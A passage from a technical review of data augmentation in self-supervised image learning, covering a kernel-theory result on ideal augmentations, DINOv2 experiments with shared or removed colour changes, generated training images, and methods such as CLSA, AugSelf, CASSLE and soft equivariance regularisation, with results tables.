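Their augmentation has only two options. Half the time it leaves the input alone, and half the time it applies a transformation T. Let Φ hold the features of the training inputs, let K = Φ^⊤Φ measure how similar those inputs are, and write the target embedding as CΦ^⊤. For VICReg and a close relative of SimCLR's loss, the transformation is

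$$T = \Phi C^\top (CKC^\top)^{-1} C\Phi^\top$$

T is a projection, so applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. It keeps the part of the features that determines the target and deletes everything else. An encoder that gives an input and its transformed copy the same output can't use the deleted part, and the terms that prevent collapse make it use everything T keeps. In the shape and colour example, a transformation that sets colour to zero would produce an encoder for shape.

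Feigin and colleagues prove that training recovers any target on the training inputs, up to a change of coordinates that a linear probe can undo. The same result holds for Barlow Twins with a different T. The proof assumes that the target uses all its dimensions, K is invertible, and training finds the solution with the smallest weights.

Good augmentations therefore do not need to be diverse or realistic. When Feigin and colleagues converted the transformed features back into images of handwritten digits, the results looked unlike the originals and differed between kernels, even though the target was the same. So the best augmentation depends on the model as well as the task. In tests with VICReg on three image datasets, the average distance between the learned embeddings and the target was 0.14 to 0.7, compared with 120 for random embeddings.

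The result shows what augmentation can do in principle, but it isn't a practical method because constructing T requires the target embeddings in advance. In the experiments, these came from already trained networks. The guarantee also doesn't fully extend to ordinary neural networks, whose features change during training. The target still gives the lowest possible loss for these networks, but other solutions might too. Esser and colleagues note that kernel approximations are inaccurate for transformers and for networks of finite width.

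### Strength as a single scale

In all of these models, augmentation has a separate strength for each feature. What matters for the ranking in the linear example is the ratio n/v, since

$$\rho = \frac{1}{1+n/v}$$

Multiplying all the noise by the same factor leaves the order of the ratios unchanged. If shape and colour both start with a noise of 1, their correlations are 0.8 and 0.9. With a noise of 100 each, they are 0.04 and 0.08. Colour still has the higher correlation, so an encoder with one output still encodes colour and is useless for the shape task. Raising the noise on colour alone from 1 to 3 would have made the encoder encode shape instead.

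Augmentation can therefore become much stronger without changing which features survive, and a small change to the right feature can have a larger effect than a large change to all of them. In the cell images, for example, strong rotations did less harm than mild crops.

Real augmentation settings also affect several features at once. A smaller crop changes an object's apparent size and position, removes some of its parts and hides some of the background. A sweep of crop sizes changes all of these together in fixed proportions, so its peak is the best compromise among those combinations, and a different kind of augmentation could still improve on it. This would explain why Tian and colleagues' combined recipe kept improving even though crop size and colour strength each had a peak.

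## Tests that separate invariance from data variety

Changing the colours of training images has two effects. If one view of a red bus is recoloured orange and the other purple, the loss rewards the network for giving both the same output. The network also trains on orange and purple buses, which the original photographs may not include. This extra variety could improve the embeddings even if the loss didn't reward invariance to colour, much as augmentation helps networks trained on labelled images.

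An ordinary sweep over augmentation strength can't separate the effects of invariance and data variety. Stronger colour augmentation makes the two views of an image differ more, but it also makes the training images more varied, so either effect could explain a rise in accuracy. A better test would keep the variety and remove the reward for invariance.

### Giving both views the same colours

Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024) ran such a test with DINOv2 in *You Don't Need Data Augmentation in Self-Supervised Learning*. DINOv2's training procedure takes two large and eight small crops from each image and alters each crop separately. As in DINO, a student network learns to match a teacher's output for a different crop. The student also learns to predict the teacher's features for patches hidden from it, using a second loss called iBOT.

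Let c₁ and c₂ be two random crops of an image x, and let t₁ and t₂ be two random draws of the other changes, which are colour jitter, greyscale, blur, flips and solarisation. The original setup matches the outputs for

$$t_1(c_1(x)) \quad \text{and} \quad t_2(c_2(x))$$

The "shared" setup uses the same draw t for every view of an image:

$$t(c_1(x)) \quad \text{and} \quad t(c_2(x))$$

Each image gets its own draw, so the network still trains on orange and purple buses. But every view of the orange bus has the same tint, so becoming invariant to tint no longer lowers the loss.

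Two further setups remove these changes altogether. "Crop + resize" keeps only the random resized crops. "Crop" also removes the random changes in size. It resizes each image to 256 by 256 pixels, then cuts out squares of 224 and 98 pixels without enlarging them. Any two large squares share at least 73% of their area, and each large square contains at least 45% of each small one.

The researchers also measured invariance, using the cosine similarity between embeddings of augmented views:

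| Setup | Varied colours in training | Views differ in colour change | Random crop sizes | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | yes | yes | 0.69 |
| Shared | yes | no | yes | 0.64 |
| Crop + resize | no | no | yes | 0.58 |
| Crop | no | no | no | 0.56 |

The shared encoder was less invariant than the original one but more invariant than the encoders trained without colour changes. Its invariance was roughly halfway between that of the original and crop + resize encoders. Varied training images apparently produce some invariance even when the loss doesn't require it, so the shared setup removes only part of the invariance.

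### Accuracy with more data and longer training

Moutakanni and colleagues trained vision transformers of several sizes, from DINOv2's small model (22 million parameters) to its large one (304 million), on three datasets. These are the differences in ImageNet linear-probe accuracy for the large model:

| Training data | Approximate number of images | Shared compared with original |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 1.3 million | −1.3 points |
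| ImageNet-22k | 14 million | −1.0 |
| LVD-142M | 142 million | −0.4 |

Both setups scored well above 80% on every dataset. The gap between them also narrowed with longer training.

Removing the colour changes completely did much more harm on the smallest dataset, where crop + resize fell further behind the original setup than shared did and had lower accuracy on all five main benchmarks. But with enough data, even crop + resize did well. *DINO-MX* (2025), which presents a framework for training such models, describes the gap as nearly disappearing by 142 million images. It interprets the study as evidence that more data, larger models and longer training can all compensate for missing augmentation.

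The crop encoder also did much better than earlier models trained without colour augmentation. The table compares it with a masked autoencoder and I-JEPA, which predicts the features of hidden parts of an image instead of their pixels. The first three scores are classification accuracies, and the ADE20k score measures how well a linear model labels each pixel. The last column gives the error in estimating depth, where lower is better.

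| Model | Training data | ImageNet | Places205 | iNaturalist 2018 | ADE20k | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 with crop, large | ImageNet-22k | 84.0% | 65.1% | 75.1% | 43.5 | 0.411 |
| I-JEPA, giant | ImageNet-22k | 71.3% | 59.1% | 55.3% | 32.0 | 0.521 |
| I-JEPA, huge | ImageNet-1k | 79.3% | 58.4% | 47.6% | 31.1 | 0.537 |
| Masked autoencoder, huge | ImageNet-1k | 78.0% | 56.0% | 42.2% | 33.3 | 0.482 |

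The last two models had far less training data, so the fairest comparison for DINOv2 is with the giant I-JEPA model, which is larger and used the same dataset. DINOv2 outperformed it on every task. A joint-embedding method can evidently produce very good embeddings without colour changes, blur or flips.

### Is the main benefit more training images?

Moutakanni and colleagues conclude that augmentation helps mainly by increasing the number and variety of training images, and that the invariance it enforces is secondary. The ImageNet-1k results support this. Removing the reward for invariance to colour lowered the score by 1.3 points, and removing the varied colours as well lowered it much more.

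Dataset size may matter because it affects how often training repeats each image. DINOv2's shorter training schedule uses 2,048 images per step for 125,000 steps, which is about 200 passes through ImageNet-1k but fewer than two through LVD-142M. Changing an image's colours adds variety when the image is repeated, but this probably helps little if the network trains on each image only once or twice.

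The evidence still doesn't fully support the conclusion. The shared encoder kept much of its invariance, so the 1.3 points understate what invariance to colour might contribute. It was also more invariant than the crop + resize encoder, so the difference between those two doesn't isolate the effect of variety.

The three datasets differ in more than size. LVD-142M is curated, and curation can matter a great deal. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) compared a curated mixture with the raw pool of web images it mostly came from. After equally long training, accuracy on iNaturalist 2021 was 87.0% with the mixture and 70.1% with the raw pool. A larger but uncurated dataset might not reduce the need for augmentation as much as LVD-142M did.

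The study also compares its 1.2-point loss (1.3 elsewhere in the paper) with the 27.6 points that SimCLR loses on ImageNet when cropping is the only augmentation. The two losses are not directly comparable, because SimCLR's comes from removing the colour changes completely, while the study's comes from sharing them between views. The equivalent DINOv2 setup is crop + resize, which did worse than the shared setup.

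In theory, more data should not always be enough, and Van Assel and colleagues proved this for linear models. In the shape and colour example, if both views shared the same colour noise, the correlation between their colours would rise to 1. An encoder with one output would then always keep colour, however strong the noise was.

The large DINOv2 model has 1,024 outputs, so it has room for both kinds of feature, and a linear probe can give colour no weight. Different crops of an image also differ somewhat in colour. One crop of a dog on a lawn may be mostly brown and another mostly green, even if both have the same tint. So the theory and the experiment are compatible, but a nearest-neighbour test or a much smaller embedding might show a larger drop in accuracy.

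### Cropping remained in every setup

None of these experiments shows that training works when the two views are identical. Even the crop setup matches a small part of an image to a much larger part and hides patches from the student. Moutakanni and colleagues also ran a test without masking or the iBOT loss, but it still used crops. Their title therefore overstates the result if it means that training needs no augmentation at all.

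Other evidence suggests that the two views must differ in some way. Half-Swingers did far worse when Fuller and colleagues gave both views the same augmentation. The views then had the same crop as well as the same colours, which might explain why sharing augmentations did much more harm there than in DINOv2, although the training methods and tests also differed.

*Clustering Properties of Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) reports a similar result on a smaller scale. It trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-100 with ReSA, a method that uses one of the views to work out how images group together. Removing colour jitter, greyscale or blur from that view improved the embeddings, but replacing its random crop with a fixed central one made them much worse. The experiment doesn't show that colour augmentation was unnecessary, because the other view kept all the usual augmentations and so the two views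 still differed in colour.

The crop setup also fits Feigin and colleagues' proof that a single well-chosen transformation can be enough for kernel models, but cropping may not be the right transformation for every method. In *Scalable Patch-Level Self-Supervised Learning*, removing colour augmentation greatly reduced accuracy even for a large model trained on ImageNet-22k, so scale does not always replace it. None of these later studies repeats the full comparison of original, shared and crop-only training with a different method. Such a comparison would help settle the disagreement.

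### The best strength falls as data are added

Removing an augmentation completely doesn't show how its best strength depends on the amount of data. In *Do Generated Data Always Help Contrastive Learning?*, Wang, Zhang and Wang (2024) tested this by training SimCLR on CIFAR-10 with different minimum crop areas. To get more data, they trained an image generator on CIFAR-10 itself and added its images to the real ones.

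| Training images | Best minimum crop area |
|---|---|
| 25,000 real | 2% |
| 50,000 real | 8% |
| 50,000 real + 100,000 generated | 20% |
| 50,000 real + 1 million generated | 30% |

The best augmentation became weaker at every step. The first two rows contain only real photographs, so the trend isn't limited to generated images.

This is what the augmentation graph predicts. In the number example, the class 0, 1, 2 needs shifts of up to 0.5 to connect it. If 0.5 and 1.5 join the class, shifts of up to 0.25 are enough. Wang and colleagues prove a bound on the linear-probe error that includes this effect:

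$$\text{error} \leq \frac{8\alpha}{\lambda} + 16\alpha + 2(1-\beta)D$$

As before, α is the label-change rate and λ measures the graph's connectivity. The share of real images in the training data is β, and D is the distance between the distributions of real and generated images. Stronger augmentation raises both α and λ, but more data raises only λ. With more data, weaker augmentation can therefore keep the graph connected enough while changing fewer labels.

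Repetition could also explain the crop results. Wang and colleagues kept the number of training steps fixed in their main experiments, which meant 1,000 passes through CIFAR-10 alone but fewer than 50 through the set with a million generated images. Chou found that supervised networks also did best with weaker augmentation when they made fewer passes through the data. The crop results therefore support the view that data and augmentation can partly replace each other, but they don't show whether augmentation matters because it adds variety or because it connects images of the same class.

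Adding images without weakening the augmentation can make embeddings worse. When Wang and colleagues added a million images from an older generator, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.33% to 90.27%. Images from a better generator avoided the loss but barely raised accuracy. They then tried two remedies with the better generator. They repeated each real image ten times, and they weakened the augmentation by raising the minimum crop from 8% to 20%, halving the strength of colour jitter and applying it half as often.

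| Generated images | Real images repeated | Weaker augmentation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 91.33% |
| yes | no | no | 91.35% |
| yes | yes | no | 91.92% |
| yes | no | yes | 93.21% |
| yes | yes | yes | 93.57% |

Most of the improvement came from weakening the augmentation. The table has no row for weaker augmentation without generated images, but in the crop sweep, real images alone did best at the standard 8%. Compared with training on real images alone, both remedies together also raised accuracy from 66.8% to 69.6% on CIFAR-100 and from 47.2% to 48.4% on Tiny ImageNet. But BYOL with generated images scored 92.9% whether or not it used the remedies.

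These results are a reason to keep strong augmentation for small datasets, or at least to test it. Even the large retinal study had only about as many images as ImageNet-1k, where removing colour changes hurt DINOv2. But the retinal and polyp results show that not every strong augmentation is useful on a small dataset. Generated images may also help when real ones are scarce. Starting from 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, Wang and colleagues raised accuracy from 74.8% to 77.0% by adding generated images, and to 79.2% by using both remedies as well.

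### Generated images as views

A generated image can also serve as one half of a positive pair, which can introduce changes that cropping and colour jitter can't, such as a new pose or background. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed one such method, GenView++, in *Unifying Adaptive Generative Augmentation and Quality-Driven Supervision for Contrastive Representation Learning*. For training on images alone, GenView++ pairs each real photograph with a picture from a diffusion model, a generator that turns random noise into an image.

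The generator works from an embedding of the photograph with noise added, and the noise level controls the augmentation strength. Too little noise produces a near copy of the photograph, while too much may change the subject. GenView++ therefore adds less noise when the main subject is hard to pick out and more when it is prominent. During training, GenView++ gives more weight to pairs with similar foregrounds and different backgrounds.

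GenView++ raised MoCo v2's linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet by 2.5 points. This shows that generated views can be useful, but it doesn't separate the effect of invariance from that of variety, because the method both adds new training images and rewards the network for matching them to the originals. The diffusion model also brings in knowledge from its own much larger training set, which Wang and colleagues' generator did not.

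Generated views can also make other augmentations unnecessary. When *A Mutual Information Perspective on Multiple Latent Variable Generative Models* (2025) created views that already varied realistically in colour, removing colour jitter and greyscale raised linear-probe accuracy in every test. Earlier methods of generating views still benefited from the standard augmentations. The best strength of colour jitter thus depends on how much the views already differ in colour.

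### What current large models use

Models from 2025 and 2026 have mostly kept the usual augmentations. DINOv3, whose largest model has 6.7 billion parameters, still uses two large and eight small crops per image and hides 10% to 50% of the patches in some of the large crops. According to Mason and colleagues, DINOv2 and DINOv3 also use flips, colour jitter, blur and solarisation.

This doesn't show that DINOv3 needs them, since much of its training method comes from DINOv2. But part of its training was very repetitive. Its main training phase used 4,096 images per step for a million steps, and a tenth of the batches came from ImageNet-1k alone. That is about 320 passes through ImageNet-1k, compared with roughly two through the rest of the data. If augmentation mainly helps with repeated images, it could still be useful for that tenth.

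Smaller models also keep hand-made augmentations. *Escaping The Big Data Paradigm in Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2025) uses crops, flips, colour jitter, greyscale and blur. *Self-supervised Pretraining of Cell Segmentation Models* (2026) uses a similar set for microscope images, but limits colour changes to brightness and contrast. During fine-tuning on labelled cells, it limits brightness changes to 5% because stronger augmentation lowered performance. Medical scans often have no colour to change, so *A generalizable 3D framework and model for self-supervised learning in medical imaging* (2025) replaces DINOv2's colour augmentations with contrast changes and simulated scanner noise.

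Researchers still disagree about how much this dependence matters. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), a review of DINO and DINOv2, calls relying on hand-made views an important limitation, even though Moutakanni and colleagues had trained DINOv2 successfully with crops and masks a year earlier. *DINO-MX* accepts their result for large datasets but lists the lack of standard augmentations for medical images as a key problem. Both positions are reasonable if the need for augmentation depends on scale, because few medical datasets approach 142 million images.

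## Training methods that use strong augmentation without full invariance

Weakening augmentation reduces both the invariance that training rewards and the variety of the training images. Some methods keep augmentation strong and instead change the loss or the projector, so the encoder can keep more of the information that augmentation disturbs. If the embeddings then improve, full invariance was probably making them worse. Four of the five main designs date from 2021 to 2023, and the fifth, soft equivariance regularisation, dates from March 2026.

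### A softer target for strongly altered images

*Contrastive Learning with Stronger Augmentations* (Wang and Qi, 2021) introduced CLSA, which adds a third view of each image to MoCo v2. Two views get the usual augmentations. For the third, CLSA picks one of 14 operations, such as shearing, rotating by up to 30 degrees or inverting the colours, and applies it with a probability of 50%. It does this five times.

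MoCo v2's contrastive loss turns the similarities between an output z and a set of candidates into probabilities p(j | z) that candidate j is the match. The candidates are the output from the other view of the same image and 65,536 stored outputs from other images.

The usual loss pushes this probability towards 1 for the partner and 0 for everything else. CLSA keeps that loss for the two ordinary views and adds a term for the strong view:

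$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{strong}} = -\sum_j p(j \mid z_{\text{ordinary}})\,\log p(j \mid z_{\text{strong}})$$

Suppose the candidates are the partner, another dog and a lorry, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the ordinary view and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for the strong view. The usual loss would keep pulling the strong view towards its partner and away from the other dog. CLSA moves the strong view closer to the other dog and leaves the partner's probability alone, because it is already the same for both views.

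| Training for 200 epochs | ImageNet linear probe |
|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 67.5% |
| MoCo v2, one view strongly altered | 67.7% |
| MoCo v2, both views strongly altered | 67.0% |
| Third, strong view with the usual loss | 68.0% |
| Third, strong view with CLSA's loss | 69.4% |

The last two rows differ only in the loss on the strong view, so the softer target added 1.4 points. The third view also slows training. With about equal computing time, CLSA's lead over MoCo v2 fell from 1.9 points to 0.8. After 200 epochs, the full recipe of Tian and colleagues reached 70.1% with an ordinary contrastive loss, slightly better than CLSA. Strong augmentation therefore doesn't always need a softer target, at least when researchers choose the augmentations carefully.

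CLSA also pushes the encoder towards invariance. If the stored outputs vary in every direction, two views can produce identical probabilities only if their own outputs are identical, so the new loss term is lowest when the strong view's output exactly matches the ordinary view's. In a nearest-neighbour test on strongly altered images, CLSA beat MoCo v2 by 8.2 points, so it probably made the encoder more invariant to those distortions. Its gains support a gentler way of learning from strong views, but they provide little evidence about whether invariance itself is harmful.

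ReSA, a newer method from *Clustering Properties of Self-Supervised Learning*, has a similar design. It applies weaker augmentation only to the view it uses to group images, because strong distortion could put images in the wrong groups.

### Predicting how two views differ

AugSelf, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2021, works against invariance more directly. Two views pass through the encoder, and their embeddings go to the projector for the usual loss. The embeddings also go to small extra networks, which predict the difference between the two augmentations. For crops, this is the difference in position and size. For colour jitter, it is the difference in the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue settings. With SimSiam, the total loss is

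$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SimSiam}} + \lambda \sum_{a}\left\lVert \phi_a\big(f(v_1), f(v_2)\big) - (\omega_1^a - \omega_2^a)\right\rVert^2$$

where a is either cropping or colour jitter, f(v₁) and f(v₂) are the embeddings, ω₁ and ω₂ are the augmentation settings, and φ is an extra network that the researchers discard after training. The extra network can predict a difference in brightness only if the embeddings contain information about brightness. The projector can still remove that information before the SimSiam loss applies.

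Raising λ gives the prediction task more weight. These are linear-probe accuracies for a ResNet-18 trained on STL-10, a dataset of everyday objects and animals:

| λ | STL-10 | Flowers | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (SimSiam alone) | 85.2% | 59.2% | 34.0% |
| 0.5 | 86.1% | 70.9% | 39.9% |
| 1 | 85.7% | 72.2% | 41.6% |
| 2 | 84.6% | 72.4% | 41.7% |

Giving the extra loss a small weight λ improved accuracy on STL-10, flowers and food. Raising λ above 0.5 lowered accuracy on STL-10 but raised it on the other two, where colour matters more. Most of the gain on flowers came from predicting colour, which alone gave 71.1% accuracy, compared with 62.1% for predicting crops. AugSelf also reduced the error in locating birds by 27% with a larger SimSiam network and by 12% with MoCo.

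Even so, the team's cosine measure of invariance barely changed with SimSiam or three other methods. The largest change was a fall of 0.010 for BYOL. The team measured invariance after the projector, whereas AugSelf's loss acts on the embeddings before it. The result therefore shows that the prediction task hardly interfered with the invariance loss, but not that the embeddings stayed equally invariant.

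### Telling the projector which augmentation was used

CASSLE, from *Augmentation-aware Self-supervised Learning with Conditioned Projector*, needs no extra loss. It describes each view's augmentation with 14 numbers, including the crop's position, the jitter settings and whether the view is grey. A small network γ turns these into 64 numbers, which join the embedding as input to the projector:

$$z = g\big([\,f(v),\ \gamma(\omega)\,]\big)$$

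If colour jitter turns a red bus orange, an ordinary projector receives no direct information about whether the bus was originally orange. A projector that receives the hue setting can correct for the change, but only if the embedding still contains the bus's colour, so keeping colour becomes useful for matching views. Giving a trained projector the settings from an unrelated augmentation lowered the similarity between two views in 92% of cases, so the projector was using this information.

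The CASSLE paper also tested how easily augmented views could be matched to their original images using the output of each layer. Matching was harder with CASSLE's encoder embeddings than with those of MoCo v2 or AugSelf, but about equally easy after the projector. In CASSLE, therefore, more of the invariance arises in the projector instead of the encoder.

CASSLE beat SimCLR on 12 of 13 downstream tasks when both were trained on ImageNet-100, but on only three with the full ImageNet. Scores for four of the tasks are below, with accuracy for the first three and R² × 100 for the last, which is locating points on faces.

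| Training data | Method | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Birds | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | SimCLR | 61.4% | 83.4% | 31.0% | 88.6 |
| ImageNet-100 | + AugSelf | 62.7% | 85.8% | 34.2% | 88.3 |
| ImageNet-100 | + CASSLE | 64.4% | 85.2% | 33.2% | 88.9 |
| ImageNet | SimCLR | 71.4% | 88.2% | 38.3% | 88.3 |
| ImageNet | + AugSelf | 73.4% | 90.8% | 40.8% | 90.3 |
| ImageNet | + CASSLE | 70.2% | 88.1% | 35.3% | 88.6 |

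With more training data, AugSelf still had an advantage on 12 of the 13 tasks. CASSLE's failure at this scale therefore doesn't mean that the standard encoder had already kept all the useful information.

Zhang and Ma (2022), in *Rethinking the Augmentation Module in Contrastive Learning*, gave the augmentation settings to the projector. This change alone raised SimSiam's accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 63.9% to 66.4%. They also trained a probe to sort the difference in jitter strength between two views into ten classes. On the embeddings, the probe's accuracy was 25.0% when the projector did not receive the settings and 65.3% when it did. On the projector's output, its accuracy was 12.1%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

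A newer approach has the network infer how two views differ. If the inferred description can include any difference, the network can use it to explain low-level pixel changes, which brings back the shortcuts that strong augmentation should prevent (*Self-Supervised Learning from Structural Invariance*, 2026). The paper's method, AdaSSL, can avoid this by inferring the description from a substitute view. The substitute should differ from the original in content much as the real partner does, but have unrelated low-level differences.

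### Different losses at different depths

Zhang and Ma's main idea was to introduce augmentations gradually through the network. They divided a ResNet into four stages and applied a separate loss after each one. The first stage trained on views with crops and colour jitter. The second added greyscale, the third added blur, and the fourth added flips, so only the fourth and deepest stage trained for invariance to all of them.

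Combined with the augmentation settings, this raised SimSiam's ImageNet accuracy only from 69.9% to 70.1%. Accuracy rose more on datasets with finer distinctions, from 89.9% to 92.3% on flowers and from 32.1% to 38.1% on iNaturalist 2019.

Soft equivariance regularisation, or SER, also treats depths differently, but it trains an early layer to respond predictably to changes. Lee and colleagues, a different team from AugSelf's, tested it mainly with MoCo v3 and a small vision transformer with 12 blocks. Almost all images go through ordinary training. About 1% of each batch, or 20 images out of 2,048, follow a different procedure:

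1. The program makes two views with flips, quarter turns, changes of scale and the usual colour changes, but no crops.
2. It takes the grid of patch features after the third block.
3. It rearranges the first view's grid to match the known geometric difference between the views. If the second view is a quarter turn from the first, it turns the grid by the same amount.
4. A contrastive loss pulls together the features at corresponding positions and pushes away features from other images.

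The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{invariance}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{equivariance}}$$

The invariance loss still applies to the final embedding of every image, including rotated ones. The second term excludes crops because no operation on the grid can restore the part of an image that a crop removed.

The third block suits this loss because its features still form a grid that can be turned or flipped. The final embedding is a single vector, with no positions to rearrange. Applying the loss to the patch features of later blocks made the final layer more equivariant but lowered accuracy:

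| Equivariance loss applied at | ImageNet linear probe | Rotation equivariance of final layer |
|---|---|---|
| No layer (MoCo v3) | 68.44% | 0.804 |
| Block 3 | 69.28% | 0.840 |
| Block 9 | 68.72% | 0.888 |
| Block 12 | 68.18% | 0.924 |

Moving AugSelf's loss from the last block to the third raised its accuracy from 67.55% to 68.23%, but this was still below MoCo v3 alone. EquiMod, which learns to predict how an embedding changes, improved from 68.95% to 69.51% after the same move. The two kinds of loss seem to interfere less when they apply to different layers.

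*Self-Supervised Learning Based on Transformed Image Reconstruction for Equivariance-Coherent Feature Representation* (2025) adds reconstruction of transformed images to joint-embedding training. In its tests, DINO, DINOv2 and MoCo were worse at predicting rotation than the reconstruction methods MAE and I-JEPA. With the extra task, a small vision transformer performed nearly as well as much larger reconstruction models, and slightly better than standard joint-embedding methods on tasks that benefit from invariance.

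### Whether these methods tolerate stronger augmentation

If full invariance is what makes strong augmentation harmful, these methods should lose less accuracy as augmentation gets stronger. Two of the papers tested this by adding random quarter turns. The scores are linear-probe accuracies on the dataset used for training:

| Training data | Method | Without rotation | With rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
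| STL-10 | SimSiam | 85.2% | 80.1% |
| STL-10 | SimSiam + AugSelf | 85.7% | 82.7% |
| ImageNet-100 | SimSiam | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| ImageNet-100 | Depth-specific, rotation in last stage only | 67.1% | 66.2% |
| ImageNet-100 | Depth-specific, rotation in all stages | 67.1% | 60.9% |

AugSelf reduced the accuracy lost to rotation from 5.1 points to 3.0, and limiting rotation to the last stage reduced it from 2.6 to 0.9. On CIFAR-100, AugSelf reduced the loss from 4.7 points to 0.4. Much of the harm from rotation therefore seems to come from requiring invariance to it throughout the encoder. But rotation still lowered accuracy on the training dataset in every case, so the choice of augmentation matters even with these methods.

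The AugSelf team varied the strength of colour jitter and found that AugSelf helped at every strength. Wang and Qi varied how many times the program picked an operation for CLSA's strong view. After 100 epochs, nearest-neighbour accuracy was 51.9% with no extra operations, 52.8% with three, 53.0% with five and 52.6% with seven. These differences are small and the drop at seven could be noise, but there is no sign that accuracy would keep rising.

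### Which tasks gain most

The table compares each method's gains over its own baseline, in points. Detection scores are average precision.

| Method and baseline | Ordinary classification | Flowers | Position or pose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLSA, MoCo v2 | +1.9 (ImageNet) | – | +0.3 (detection, fine-tuned) |
| AugSelf, SimSiam | +0.5 (STL-10) | +13.0 | +5.5 (predicting rotation) |
| CASSLE, MoCo v2 | +1.7 (CIFAR-10) | +4.1 | +0.8 (detection, frozen) |
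| Depth-specific, SimSiam | +0.2 (ImageNet) | +2.4 | +1.6 (detection, fine-tuned) |
| SER, MoCo v3 | +0.8 (ImageNet) | – | +1.7 (detection, frozen) |

All three methods that report results on both flowers and ordinary classification gain more on flowers. AugSelf removed 32% of the errors on flowers but only 3% on STL-10, and the depth-specific method removed 24% on flowers and under 1% on ImageNet, so the larger gains aren't just because flower accuracy had more room to improve. They are good evidence that standard training had discarded colour information that flower classification needed.

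The evidence for position and pose is weaker. SER raised detection from 22.5 to 24.2, but AugSelf lowered it to 19.7 in the same tests, even though AugSelf trains the encoder to keep information about crop position. On ImageNet-100, CASSLE's gains in locating facial landmarks were only 0.2 to 0.5 points for three ResNet-50 methods. Ericsson and Gouk found a much larger improvement in their own face tests when they removed crops and flips from training.

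### Other explanations for the gains

Some of AugSelf's benefit probably comes from learning new features, as well as from preserving those that invariance would remove. Training only to predict colour settings, without SimSiam, raised flower accuracy from 26.1% for an untrained network to 54.4%, not far below SimSiam's 59.2%. Training only to predict flips or blur gave worse results than no training. Adding AugSelf to SimSiam also improved aircraft accuracy by 7.1 points, and colour seems unlikely to explain much of that gain.

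Control experiments help separate these effects for other methods. Zhang and Ma applied four losses at four depths but used the same augmentations for all four. Accuracy on ImageNet-100 was 64.0%, almost the same as SimSiam's 63.9% and well below the full method's 67.1%, so the extra losses alone explain very little of the gain. For SER, training on the modified batches without the equivariance loss raised accuracy from 68.44% to 68.82%. Adding the loss raised it another 0.46 points, just over half of the total gain.

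SER's improvement also varied with the evaluation method, from 0.84 points with a linear probe to 0.20 with a small neural network and 0.08 with nearest neighbours. The equivariance loss may mostly have made existing information easier for a linear classifier to use.

SER is also sensitive to its settings. Its best setting applied the new procedure to 1% of each batch. At 2%, accuracy fell to 68.30%, below the baseline. Raising λ from 0.5 to 5 also removed the benefit of the equivariance loss, although accuracy stayed above MoCo v3's. A gain of less than a point is hard to interpret when small changes to the settings can cancel it.

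Reported results for the same baseline can differ by more than the gain from a new method. In a test with five labelled examples of each kind of flower, an earlier paper reported 67.9% for MoCo. When the AugSelf team trained MoCo themselves, they got 78.5%, and adding AugSelf raised this to 81.7%. The gap between the two baselines is more than three times the gain from AugSelf. The team's comparison is still fair because it uses their own baseline, but a comparison with the published figure would have greatly overstated the gain.

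The CASSLE paper is more exposed to this problem. It used published results for baselines unless its own runs differed by at least two points, and many of CASSLE's gains are smaller than that. When CASSLE and AugSelf both used only the crop and jitter settings, AugSelf ranked slightly higher on average across the 13 tasks. CASSLE ranked higher only when its projector also received either the blur, flip and greyscale settings or the change in each view's average colour.

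All of these methods were tested on ImageNet or smaller datasets. In the DINOv2 experiments, the benefit of giving the two views different colours shrank as the training data grew. A similar comparison at that scale would show whether preserving augmentation information still improves colour-dependent tasks.
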